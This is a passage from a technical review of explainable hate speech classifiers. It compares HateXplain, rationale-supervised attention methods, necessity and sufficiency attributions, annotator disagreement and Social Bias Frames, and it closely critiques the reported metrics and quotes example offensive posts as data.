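- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP): toxic posts about immigrants against normal posts about other things. A low score means that the classifier misses attacks on immigrants.

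HateXplain combines the scores for the ten communities in its dataset using a generalised mean that gives more weight to the lowest scores. It raises each score to the power −5, averages the results, and raises that average to the power −1/5. If nine communities scored 0.85 and one scored 0.60, the combined score would be 0.79, compared with an ordinary average of 0.825.

With highlights, BERT's subgroup score rose from 0.762 to 0.807, its BPSN score from 0.709 to 0.745, and its BNSP score from 0.757 to 0.763. The recurrent network's subgroup score also rose, from 0.653 to 0.691, but its BPSN score fell from 0.662 to 0.636, so the paper's statement that highlights reduce bias on every measure is true only of BERT.

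Highlights might plausibly help because, in a normal post that mentions immigrants, the training target spreads attention evenly over all the words, which discourages the network from fixating on the group's name. In a hateful post, the target also includes the words around the name.

BERT's higher subgroup score means that it became better at ranking toxic posts above normal ones when both mention the same community. Better ranking does not guarantee fair treatment. Borkan and colleagues show that a classifier can give every post about one group a slightly higher score without changing these measures, as long as the order of the posts stays the same. The measures also assume reliable labels, but the dataset's alpha is only 0.46. A community needed only 100 posts in the whole dataset to be included, so the smallest may have about ten in the test set, and the generalised mean gives the lowest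 scores the most influence. Even for the best model, the subgroup score for posts about Asians was only around 0.7.

Fairness in the labels can also differ from fairness in the explanations. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, added highlight training to RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. Agreement with human highlights rose from 0.55 to 0.58 under one attribution method and from 0.47 to 0.50 under SHAP. The gap between the groups with the most and least plausible explanations narrowed only slightly, from 0.058 to 0.052 under the first method and from 0.049 to 0.043 under SHAP. Changes this small call for caution, particularly because the paper reports plain RoBERTa's accuracy as 0.692 in one table and 0.748 in another.

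### A second set of runs

Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, trained the same kind of BERT model with different values of λ. At λ = 0.001 the highlights have almost no influence, so comparing that run with the one at λ = 100 is close to comparing training with and without highlights.

| Measure for BERT (word scores from attention) | Mathew and colleagues, without → with highlights | Mehra and colleagues, λ = 0.001 → λ = 100 |
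|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 → 0.698 | 0.669 → 0.689 |
| Subgroup score | 0.762 → 0.807 | 0.814 → 0.761 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.445 → 0.567 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.415 → 0.585 |
| Sufficiency | 0.057 → 0.160 | 0.122 → 0.070 |

Only accuracy moves in the same direction in both columns. In the later runs, training on the highlights did make BERT's attention more plausible and more faithful, but the subgroup score fell by about as much as it had risen in the original. Mathew and colleagues report that plausibility and sufficiency improved as they raised λ, which agrees better with the later runs than with their own main results.

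The cause of the reversal is unclear. It could be the number of attention heads trained (Mathew and colleagues tried 1, 6 and 12) or chance, since neither table shows how much the scores vary between repeated runs. The safest reading is that highlights can pull a classifier's attention towards the words people mark, but the evidence that they reduce bias is too unstable to rely on.

### The trouble with deleted words

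LIME, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all work by deleting words. If we delete the classifier's five words from the bike post, this remains:

> More on our street. Lock up your these their own.

Deleting words leaves text that no one would write and that the classifier never saw in training. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, lists this as a standing criticism of deletion tests. If the classifier's score falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may be reacting to a strange input.

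Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They say that, for a given trained model, the score clearly fell because someone removed the words. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. When an input is unlike anything in that data, the model's output depends partly on accidents such as its random starting values, and so does the explanation.

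Their remedy is to include similar inputs in training. They add a second copy of each text with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random, and keep the original label. Across six datasets, none of them about hate speech, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. For one way of choosing the words, comprehensiveness dropped by as much as 24 points out of 100. Rows in the HateXplain results mostly differ by a few hundredths, far less than this change in training can shift the scores.

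The remedy might not suit hate speech classifiers, because a random half of a hateful post is often harmless. A model that learns to label "our street your own" as hateful could flag more innocent posts.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Another reply is to replace the words instead of deleting them. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, use a language model to fill the gaps with new text and give each word two scores in place of one:

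- Necessity is the share of altered versions in which replacing the word, sometimes along with others, changes the verdict.
- Sufficiency is the share of altered versions that keep the verdict when the word stays and other words change. It applies the same idea as the ERASER measure to a single word, but here a high value means that the word is enough.

Their example is "I hate women". A good classifier should give "women" high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, and low sufficiency, because most sentences about women are harmless. An ordinary attribution can't express this difference because it gives "women" only one number. A high number could mean either that hate speech needs a target or that the classifier flags any mention of women.

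The method creates about 100 altered versions per word. Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model only on posts that annotators had labelled neutral. Otherwise the model might complete a sentence about Muslims with new abuse, and the classifier would correctly flag the result for reasons unrelated to the word being tested.

They trained six BERT classifiers on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected, a larger Twitter collection and a set of Reddit posts, using either hate labels or broader abuse labels. They computed the scores on explicitly hateful test sentences, and then counted how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly ones. These are the results for the word "Muslims":

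| Training data and labels | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets, hate | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson tweets, abuse | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Larger Twitter set, hate | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Larger Twitter set, abuse | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Reddit posts, hate | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
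| Reddit posts, abuse | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The two abuse classifiers trained on tweets have nearly the same SHAP score, 0.37 and 0.39, but one flags 22% of the harmless sentences and the other 78%. Their sufficiency scores differ clearly. LIME gives "Muslims" a score near zero for a classifier that flags 78% of harmless mentions, so a developer who relied on LIME would miss the fault. For "women", the hate classifier trained on the larger Twitter set has a sufficiency of only 0.29 and flags 2% of harmless mentions.

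Low necessity points to a different fault, which is flagging insults that aren't aimed at people. The abuse classifier trained on the larger Twitter set has the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flags 37% of insults aimed at objects such as vegetables and cocktails. The Reddit hate classifier, with necessity above 0.95 for both groups, flags none of them.

The close match between sufficiency and false alarms is partly a result of how sufficiency is measured. Keeping "Muslims", filling the rest of the sentence with neutral text and checking the classifier's output is nearly the same as testing the classifier on neutral sentences about Muslims. The score is still just as useful to a developer, who can also read the altered sentences and judge whether they are a fair test. But the evidence comes from short template sentences about two groups, and the generated text gets worse as the number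 of gaps grows.

Filling gaps with generated text doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs either. Hase and colleagues tried a version of this with a different generator, and classifiers often lost over 10 points more accuracy than under the best alternative. They treat lost accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input. It could also mean that the new words changed the sentence's meaning, which is what the replacement is meant to do when testing whether a word was necessary.

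HateXplain's highlights also fail to capture this distinction. An annotator who marks "immigrants" in the bike post probably means that the insult needs a target, but the training label gives only a weight for the word. A network can fit that weight by treating the name alone as sufficient evidence of hate. Mehra and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the names of target groups during training, but the subgroup score fell from 0.761 to 0.730. They suggest that without the names, a model can't distinguish a call to get rid of a group of people from a plan to throw out rubbish.

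## Later models trained on highlights, and annotators who disagree

An annotator who finds a whole post hateful may highlight every word. The training method of Mathew and colleagues then gives every word the same target weight, as it does for a normal post. Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) argue in *Why Is It Hate Speech?* that using the same target for hateful and harmless posts limits the classifier. They and later researchers looked for better ways to use the same highlights.

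### Restoring hidden highlights

Kim and colleagues train BERT in two stages and call the method Masked Rationale Prediction. In the first stage, each word gets a mark of 1 if more than half of the annotators highlighted it and 0 if not. Every word of a normal post gets a 0, so a fully highlighted post no longer resembles a harmless one. The model receives the post with a random half of the marks and has to predict the rest. For the post about the bikes, it might receive a 1 for "idiots" and "buy" and a 0 for "bikes", and have to predict the marks for "never" and "own".

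In the second stage, the same network, with a new output layer, learns to classify posts as hateful, offensive or normal from their words, without the marks.

Two other models help show what the highlights contributed. One predicted hidden words instead of hidden marks, so it got extra training on the posts but no highlights. The other predicted all the marks, with none given as input.

| Training before classification | Accuracy | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP | Token F1 (attention) |
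|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.497 |
| Restore hidden words | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.677 | 0.809 | 0.435 |
| Predict all marks | 0.707 | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.848 | 0.503 |
| Restore half of the marks | 0.704 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 | 0.504 |

The largest gain is in BNSP, which is low when a classifier misses attacks on a group. It rose from 0.757 to 0.854, but training only on restoring words raised it to 0.809, so about half of the gain came from extra training. Highlights seem to matter more for BPSN, which is low when a classifier rates harmless mentions of a group as toxic, because restoring words lowered that score and restoring marks raised it. The paper reports no spread between runs, and the subgroup score varied by about 0.05 in earlier reruns of HateXplain models, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

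The explanations barely changed (token F1 rose from 0.497 to 0.504), probably because nothing in the second stage ties the model's attention to the words people marked.

### Fitting one attention head

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, do tie them together. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, picks one of BERT's 144 attention heads and fits its weights to the highlights while the model learns to classify:

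attention loss = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of tokens, aᵢ is the head's weight for token i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who highlighted anything marked that token. As in Mathew and colleagues' method, training multiplies this loss by a factor, here called α, and adds it to the label loss. The weights add up to 1, so they can't all reach 1. If people marked "idiots never buy their own", the loss is lowest when each of those five words has a weight of 0.2 and the others have none. Normal posts don't count towards the attention loss, which avoids the clash that Kim and colleagues describe.

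With α at 10, IOU F1 reached 0.539 and token F1 reached 0.651, compared with 0.120 and 0.411 for BERT trained by Mathew and colleagues' method. Accuracy was about the same, at 0.696.

The overlap rises so much because the researchers read the explanation from the very head they trained to copy the highlights. They also tried other values of α:

| α | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Label F1 | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
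| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

Without supervision, this head's weights are almost unrelated to the highlights. A tiny α is enough to make them match more closely, and any of the twelve heads in the layer can be trained to do this, with IOU F1 between 0.528 and 0.551. Classification performance hardly changes. The trained head therefore behaves much like the taggers in the toxic spans contest, except that it is part of the classifier. The other 143 heads can still carry whatever information the label depends on.

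The scoring may also explain part of the rise. The trained head has a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579, so it marks fewer words than people do. The models in the original HateXplain experiments had to mark five words, close to the human average, so their precision and recall would be similar to each other. A head that can mark fewer words, such as only the three most likely ones, has an advantage under this scoring.

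One test post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and annotators labelled it hateful. After training, the head's attention moved to the words of the comparison, and the probability of "hateful" rose from 7% to 39%, but the model still classified the post as offensive.

### Penalties on the names of groups

Researchers can also use attributions to teach a classifier what not to rely on. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, listed 25 words for groups, such as "muslim" and "black", that strongly pushed a simple classifier towards "hate". They then penalised BERT for relying on those words.

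Their attribution method, Sampling and Occlusion, aims to isolate a word's own effect from that of its neighbours. To score "immigrants" in the bike post, a language model rewrites the nearby words many times. Each time, the method masks "immigrants" and notes how far the hate score falls. The average fall is the attribution φ, and training adds its square to the loss for every listed word w in the post:

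total loss = label loss + α Σ φ(w)²

The classifier can still use "immigrants" together with an insult, but it is penalized if the group name alone raises the score. Deleting the names from every post would also prevent this, but when Mehra and colleagues hid them, the subgroup score fell.

Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on Gab posts and tested them for false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the groups. They assumed these articles contained no hate speech.

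| Training on Gab posts | F1 on hate speech | News articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty cut false alarms from about 22% of the articles to 10% and lowered F1 by just over one point. The weaker penalty also produced a convincing drop in false alarms. Its apparent gain in F1 is not convincing, because plain BERT's F1 varied by about three points between runs. Words such as "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting" also became more important to the classifier.

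Training on highlights tends to increase the weight a classifier gives to a group's name, because annotators often mark the name as part of their reason. The penalty reduces that weight, which makes the classifier fairer but its highlights less complete. If the attribution for "immigrants" is close to zero, an explanation built from attributions will leave out the target of the abuse.

### The same words, different labels

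So far, each method has treated the majority's label and highlight as correct. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that HateXplain's annotators disagreed about the label of 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set they disagreed about 950 posts, and for 405 of these they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

In those disputes, annotators who chose different labels shared on average 59% of the words that either had highlighted, compared with 57% for annotators who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. They seem to have seen the same evidence but distinguished hateful from offensive differently, although three annotators per post are too few to rule out carelessness. Highlights therefore can't explain to a user why a post counts as hateful and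 not just offensive, since the same words support both labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained BERT on the majority label, and it was right on 80.1% of the unanimous posts and 57.9% of the disputed ones. Training on soft labels, which turn a two-to-one vote into 0.67 and 0.33, gave 80.2% and 57.7%. A third model, with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, did better on unanimous posts (82.6%) and worse on disputed ones (54.5%).

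They conclude that the labels are at fault and that no change in training will fix the problem. The gap looks less dramatic given that, by definition, one annotator in three disagrees with the majority on a disputed post. An annotator picked at random would therefore match the majority label only 67% of the time. On the posts disputed between hateful and offensive, the models' average confidence in wrong answers did fall, from 0.71 with majority labels to 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate outputs. A platform could use low confidence to identify doubtful posts and send them to a person.

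Disputed labels also make it hard to tell when a model is wrong. Two researchers reviewed the 597 test posts that the Supervised Rational Attention model had misclassified and judged that 335 had questionable labels. Removing those posts raised accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814. But they reviewed only the model's errors, and removing errors raises any model's accuracy.

### Five versions of a highlight

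Muscato and colleagues asked what happens if training keeps some of the disagreement between highlighters. They applied Masked Rationale Prediction and Supervised Rational Attention to several versions of the same highlights:

- Hard: the words that a majority marked.
- Union: every word that at least one annotator marked.
- Random: a random sample of words.
- Full: all the words in the post.
- Soft: a value for each word that reflects how many annotators marked it. These models also train on soft labels.

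In the earlier hypothetical example of three annotators marking a bike post, the hard version is "idiots" alone, the union is "these idiots never buy their own", and the soft version is the average of their marks.

The comparison with HateXplain used HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled each comment as offensive or not and highlighted their reasons. They agreed more than HateXplain's crowd workers did. Their alpha was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights, compared with 0.42 and 0.49 for HateXplain. The average overlap between two people's highlights was 0.67 in Portuguese and 0.35 in English.

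The table gives the main results. Where the paper lists several soft variants, it shows the one with the highest token F1.

| Data | Method | Highlights | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Masked Rationale Prediction | Hard | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| English | Masked Rationale Prediction | Union | 0.703 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.421 | 0.099 |
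| English | Masked Rationale Prediction | Soft | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.370 | 0.095 |
| English | Supervised Rational Attention | Hard | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| English | Supervised Rational Attention | Union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.428 | −0.031 |
| English | Supervised Rational Attention | Random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.380 | −0.010 |
| English | Supervised Rational Attention | Soft | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
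| Portuguese | Masked Rationale Prediction | Hard | 0.902 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.158 | 0.046 |
| Portuguese | Masked Rationale Prediction | Union | 0.899 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.218 | 0.204 |
| Portuguese | Masked Rationale Prediction | Soft | 0.714 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.115 |
| Portuguese | Supervised Rational Attention | Hard | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| Portuguese | Supervised Rational Attention | Union | 0.897 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
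| Portuguese | Supervised Rational Attention | Random | 0.904 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.268 | 0.073 |
| Portuguese | Supervised Rational Attention | Soft | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions generally do better, but the table only partly supports this for explanations. Soft highlights give the best token F1 in English. In Portuguese, however, the hard version of Supervised Rational Attention scores best in all four explanation columns by a wide margin.

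The soft version can preserve words that only a minority of annotators marked. One HateXplain post insults people who support illegal immigration and Muslim refugees. Two annotators labelled it hateful, and a third labelled it offensive and also marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". The hard model highlighted exactly the words one annotator had marked and classified the post as hateful. The soft model highlighted every word that anyone had marked, but it reversed the majority's label by giving "offensive" a probability of 0.7.

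Human ratings don't settle which highlights are better. Five annotators scored the soft model's highlights on 40 posts and often disagreed. One post jokes that girls are joining the Boy Scouts to bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model marked "real" and "women" but not "sandwiches", and plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The annotators also rated faithfulness by eye, but such ratings can't show what the model used, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue.

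### The best score from random highlights

The model trained on the random version has the highest IOU F1 in English, 0.557. This probably does not mean that random words teach a model to highlight better than human judgement does, which would make the measure worthless.

Muscato and colleagues describe this version only as "tokens randomly sampled". They don't state how many words they drew, or whether they drew them from the whole post or only from the highlighted words. The results suggest they used only the highlighted words, because this model reached a token F1 of 0.635, close to the 0.651 of the model trained on majority highlights. Words drawn at random from the whole post would carry no information about where people's highlights fall, so the head could do no better than spread its attention evenly.

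On that reading, "random" means that training uses only some of the words in the union. For the bike post, it might use "idiots", "buy" and "own" out of the six words that someone marked. The omitted words vary from post to post, so over thousands of posts the head learns roughly what it would have learned from the full union.

The random version may have beaten the majority version on IOU F1 because that metric has a cutoff at an overlap of 0.5, so it can rank two models differently from token F1. For example, two models might be tested on two posts, each with five words highlighted by annotators. Model A marks all five correctly in one post, and three correct and two wrong words in the other. Its token F1 averages 0.8, but only one of its highlights counts as a match, because the overlap in the other post is 3/7. Model B marks three correct words and nothing else in both posts. Its token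 F1 is lower, at 0.75, but both overlaps are 3/5, so both count as matches. The random version likewise has a higher IOU F1 but a lower token F1 than the majority version, along with lower accuracy and comprehensiveness.

The two rows may not be comparable. The explanation scores in the majority row are identical to the five-run averages that Eilertsen and colleagues published, while the random row comes from a new implementation with a fixed seed. The new experiments on HateXplain also worked best with attention averaged over all tokens, which the original method does not do. The gap of 0.018 is smaller than the 0.023 difference between the best and worst heads in the original experiments.

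A similar mismatch could explain why IOU F1 for Masked Rationale Prediction jumps from 0.141 with hard highlights to 0.495 with the union, while token F1 rises by only 0.03. The 0.141 matches the figure Kim and colleagues published. The definition of IOU F1 is also inconsistent, because the main text uses the 0.5 cutoff but the appendix gives 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), which equals token F1 for a single post. The IOU F1 and token F1 columns differ, so the researchers probably used the cutoff.

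The English result doesn't hold in Portuguese, where the same paper reports 0.373 for the random version and 0.716 for the majority version. A lead of 0.02 in IOU F1 is not evidence that one kind of highlight is better than another.

### Highlights in Hindi and Telugu

Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, collected highlights for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts from existing datasets. Agreement in the early rounds was 61–80%. They treated disagreement as a fault to correct, so they held more guidance sessions and had annotators mark the posts again, which raised overall kappa to between 0.81 and 0.85. The new highlights are more consistent, but they may reflect the guidelines more than the annotators' own views.

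One reason to collect highlights from annotators is that they can catch local idioms that models miss. A Hindi post says that anyone who feels stung may comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. Annotators marked the idiom for taking offence, the dogs and the barking. The large language models tested recognised the dogs but missed the idiom and the barking.

X-MuTeST trains a classifier's attention first on the human highlights and then on the classifier's own attributions. To compute the attributions, it runs the classifier on the full text and on each word, pair and triple of neighbouring words, and subtracts each fragment's output from the full text's. It then scores each word by averaging the differences for the fragments that contain it. The word alone counts for 0.5 of the score, pairs for 0.3 and triples for 0.2. The highest-scoring words, usually five, become the new attention target.

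Taken literally, the published formula can rank words in the wrong order. Suppose the full bike post scores 0.91, "idiots" alone 0.80 and "your" alone 0.05. The differences from the full score are 0.11 and 0.86, so the formula would rate "your" as the more important word. A large difference would indicate importance if we had removed the word from the post instead of scoring it alone. The method's good results suggest that the program does something more sensible than the formula.

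The final explanation adds the words that Llama 3.1, a large language model, lists as hateful. The table compares the full system with the best score among classifiers trained only on the human highlights.

| Language | Accuracy | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.874 → 0.888 | 0.575 → 0.623 |
| Hindi | 0.859 → 0.875 | 0.412 → 0.434 |
| English | 0.843 → 0.860 | 0.475 → 0.513 |

Some of the gain in token F1 may come from Llama rather than the training. Prompted on its own, Llama has a higher IOU F1 in Hindi than the full system (0.306 against 0.267), although it labels only 52% of the posts correctly. Because the system adds Llama's words, part of the explanation also comes from a model that played no part in the classification. On HateXplain, the system's token F1 is 0.587, higher than in the original experiments but below the 0.651 of Supervised Rational Attention.

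### Closer to people, but not clearly more faithful

In English, Supervised Rational Attention has a much higher token F1 than plain BERT's attention (0.651 against 0.497). Its comprehensiveness is slightly lower (0.417 against 0.447), so deleting the words it highlights affects the verdict no more than it does with plain BERT. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but this may have little to do with the supervised head, because common insults are often enough for a classifier to reach its verdict, whichever method highlights them.

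The gap is wider in the Portuguese results. With the same language model, Supervised Rational Attention reaches a token F1 of 0.745, against 0.683 for SHAP and 0.670 for LIME, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.454, against 0.846 for SHAP and 0.909 for LIME. Deletion tests favour LIME and SHAP, and the trained head probably marks fewer words, which leaves less to delete. Still, its highlights match the human ones most closely but account for only about half as much of the classifier's confidence as those from SHAP and LIME.

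The best evidence for highlight training comes from Rehman and colleagues, who trained two multilingual encoders with and without human highlights and explained both versions with LIME.

| Language and encoder | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, XLM-R | 0.514 → 0.549 | 0.647 → 0.740 | 0.309 → 0.138 |
| Telugu, MuRIL | 0.552 → 0.561 | 0.668 → 0.697 | 0.129 → 0.080 |
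| Hindi, XLM-R | 0.307 → 0.313 | 0.665 → 0.701 | 0.730 → 0.531 |
| Hindi, MuRIL | 0.312 → 0.316 | 0.559 → 0.689 | 0.552 → 0.494 |
| English, XLM-R | 0.389 → 0.467 | 0.650 → 0.745 | 0.124 → 0.056 |
| English, MuRIL | 0.391 → 0.455 | 0.737 → 0.799 | 0.090 → 0.086 |

Both faithfulness measures improve in all six comparisons, but the size of the improvement doesn't match the change in agreement with people. For MuRIL in Hindi, comprehensiveness rises by 0.13 while token F1 rises by only 0.004. LIME is the same before and after, so the change is in the classifier, which may now depend on fewer words or simply be more confident. Either would make its decisions easier to explain with five words, even if people would choose different ones.

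A more direct test of Supervised Rational Attention would be to switch off the trained head and see whether the labels change. If they don't, the classifier could be highlighting "idiots" through that head while its other heads flag every post that mentions immigrants.

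## Social Bias Frames and the implied stereotype

Highlighting words can't show a claim that a post leaves unsaid. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) aims to put that claim in writing. Its frame has seven questions, and the central answer is the implied statement, a short sentence giving the stereotype that the post conveys. The paper's main example is the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". None of its words is abusive, but most listeners will take it to mean that women are less qualified, because they already know the stereotype. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), a benchmark that reuses these data, points out that the sentence does less harm with "men" in place of "women".

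### Seven questions about a post

| Variable | What it records | Possible answers | "Hire more women" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Whether anyone could find the post offensive | Yes, maybe, no | Yes |
| Intent | Whether the author meant to offend | Yes, probably, probably not, no | Probably not |
| Lewdness | Whether the post contains or alludes to sexual content | Yes, maybe, no | No |
| Group or individual | Whether the offence reaches a whole group | Group, individual only | Group |
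| Target group | Which group | Free text, with a list of suggestions | Women |
| Implied statement | Which stereotype | Free text in a simple pattern | Women are less qualified |
| In-group speaker | Whether the author seems to belong to the group | Yes, maybe, no | Maybe |

The implied statement in the last column comes from Sap and colleagues, and the other answers are one reasonable way to complete the frame. The questions form a hierarchy, so an annotator who finds a post harmless skips the questions about groups, and one who sees only a personal insult names no stereotype.

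The frame separates offence from intent because people can offend without meaning to. It asks whether the author belongs to the targeted group because that changes how a reclaimed slur or a self-deprecating joke reads. The frame does not record which words are offensive. Its evidence about intent is also weak, because the annotators' instructions listed features of the text, such as jokes, insults and profanity, as signs of intent. Annotators judged 44.8% of posts offensive and 43.4% intentionally offensive, which suggests that they rarely distinguished the two.

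### Who answered the questions

Sap and colleagues collected answers for 44,671 English posts to build the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). About 15,900 posts come from Reddit. Most of these are from three forums for offensive jokes, and 2,011 are possible microaggressions (small, often unintended slights). Another 16,700 are tweets from three earlier datasets, including the one by Davidson and colleagues. The remaining 12,000 come from Gab, the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and two subreddits that the paper lists as banned for inciting violence against women.

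Three crowd workers answered the questions for each post. The corpus has 147,139 tuples (sets of answers), which name 1,414 groups and contain about 32,000 different implied statements. Agreement varied by question:

| Question | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive? | 76% | 0.51 |
| Intended? | 75% | 0.46 |
| Lewd? | 94% | 0.62 |
| Group or individual? | 74% | 0.48 |
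| Which group? | 80% | 0.50 |
| In-group speaker? | 94% | 0.17 |

The 94% agreement in the last row is barely better than chance, because annotators chose "yes" for in-group speech only 4.6% of the time. Two people who answered "yes" at random at that rate would agree on about 91% of posts.

The paper gives no agreement figure for the implied statement, the most important answer and the hardest to compare between people. The instructions also shaped this answer. Workers were asked for characteristics that US society "(usually wrongly) associates with the group", so the question was about society as much as the post. They had to write two to four stereotypes for each group, even if they saw only one implication. The task also showed them which site a post came from, but the models that Sap and colleagues trained received only the text.

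All the workers lived in the United States or Canada, and 82% were White, 4% Asian, 4% Hispanic and 4% Black. With random assignment, about 55% of posts would have had three White annotators, and only about 12% would have had at least one Black annotator. An implied statement in this corpus is therefore good evidence that a stereotype is familiar in North America. It is weaker evidence of how the targeted group understands the post, and it may be no use for posts from elsewhere, such as those alluding to the rumour about people from Henan and manhole covers, which few of these workers could have explained.

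### Turning a frame into a sequence

GPT and GPT-2, the language models that Sap and colleagues used, do one thing: they predict the next token from the tokens before it. To make them fill in frames, the researchers wrote each frame as a single sequence. For the post about the bikes it would run roughly as follows, with semicolons between the parts:

> start marker; More immigrants on our street. Lock up your bikes, these idiots never buy their own.; separator; not lewd; offensive; intended; aimed at a group; separator; immigrants; separator; immigrants steal; separator; author not in the group; end marker

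Each yes-or-no answer is one new token in the model's vocabulary. To get down to two answers per question, the researchers counted "maybe" and "probably" as yes. Training then minimises the usual loss for a language model, where N is the length of the sequence and wᵢ is the token at position i:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | all earlier tokens)

The correct token "offensive" adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Parts of the frame with no answer, such as the target group of a harmless post, add nothing. After training, the model receives only the post and generates the frame, either by taking the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or by sampling ten frames and keeping the most probable one.

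The model generates "offensive" before "immigrants steal", and each token depends only on earlier ones, so under greedy decoding the stereotype can't have influenced the verdict. The implied statement may be an excellent interpretation of the post, but it isn't a faithful explanation of how the model reached its verdict.

The model can generate an incoherent frame, for example by labeling a post harmless and then naming the group that the post offends. Constrained decoding fixes this by recalculating the probabilities of the yes-or-no answers once the model has generated a frame, then searching for the most probable combination that fits both the text and the frame's rules. This made little difference to the scores. On the development set, which is reserved for tuning, GPT-2's F1 stayed at 77.2% for offensiveness and rose from 24.0% to 25.9% for in-group speech.

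### What the first models got wrong

On the test set, GPT-2 with greedy decoding reached an F1 of 78.8% for offensiveness. Its precision was 89.8%, but its recall was 70.2%, so it missed about three in ten offensive posts. Its F1 was similar for intent (78.6%) and lewdness (80.7%) and lower for whether the post targeted a group (69.9%). It never predicted in-group speech on the test set. On the development set it had found 14% of such cases, and the other models had found none. A platform could not rely on such a model to avoid removing a group's jokes about itself.

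The implied statements were worse than these figures suggest. Sap and colleagues picked out several posts to show how they failed:

- One writer is bothered by all-female casts but admits to never having noticed the hundreds of films without female characters. Annotators wrote that women aren't good actors or can't play leading roles. The model found no target group and no stereotype.
- A post describes the election that Hamas won in Gaza as "one man, one vote, one time". Annotators wrote that Muslims are authoritarian. The model wrote that Muslims are terrorists, probably because the post also calls Hamas a terrorist group.
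- In a joke, a Black pupil misses the bin with a paper ball, and the teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The stereotype is that Black people are good at basketball. The model wrote that Black people are trash, having apparently taken the word from the bin.

The last two answers are stereotypes or insults about the right group, but they don't follow from the post. The model did better when the post already contained most of the answer's words. Such posts are easy to explain, since highlighting those words would work almost as well.

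### Why word overlap is weak evidence

Sap and colleagues scored the generated text mainly with BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how many words it shares with the annotators' versions. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order and computes F1 from its length. For the post about Hamas, compare two possible answers with the annotators' statement "muslims are authoritarian":

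- "Muslims are terrorists" shares two of its three words, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and the score is 0.67.
- "Islam promotes controlling governments", which another annotation for the same post gives, shares no words and scores 0.

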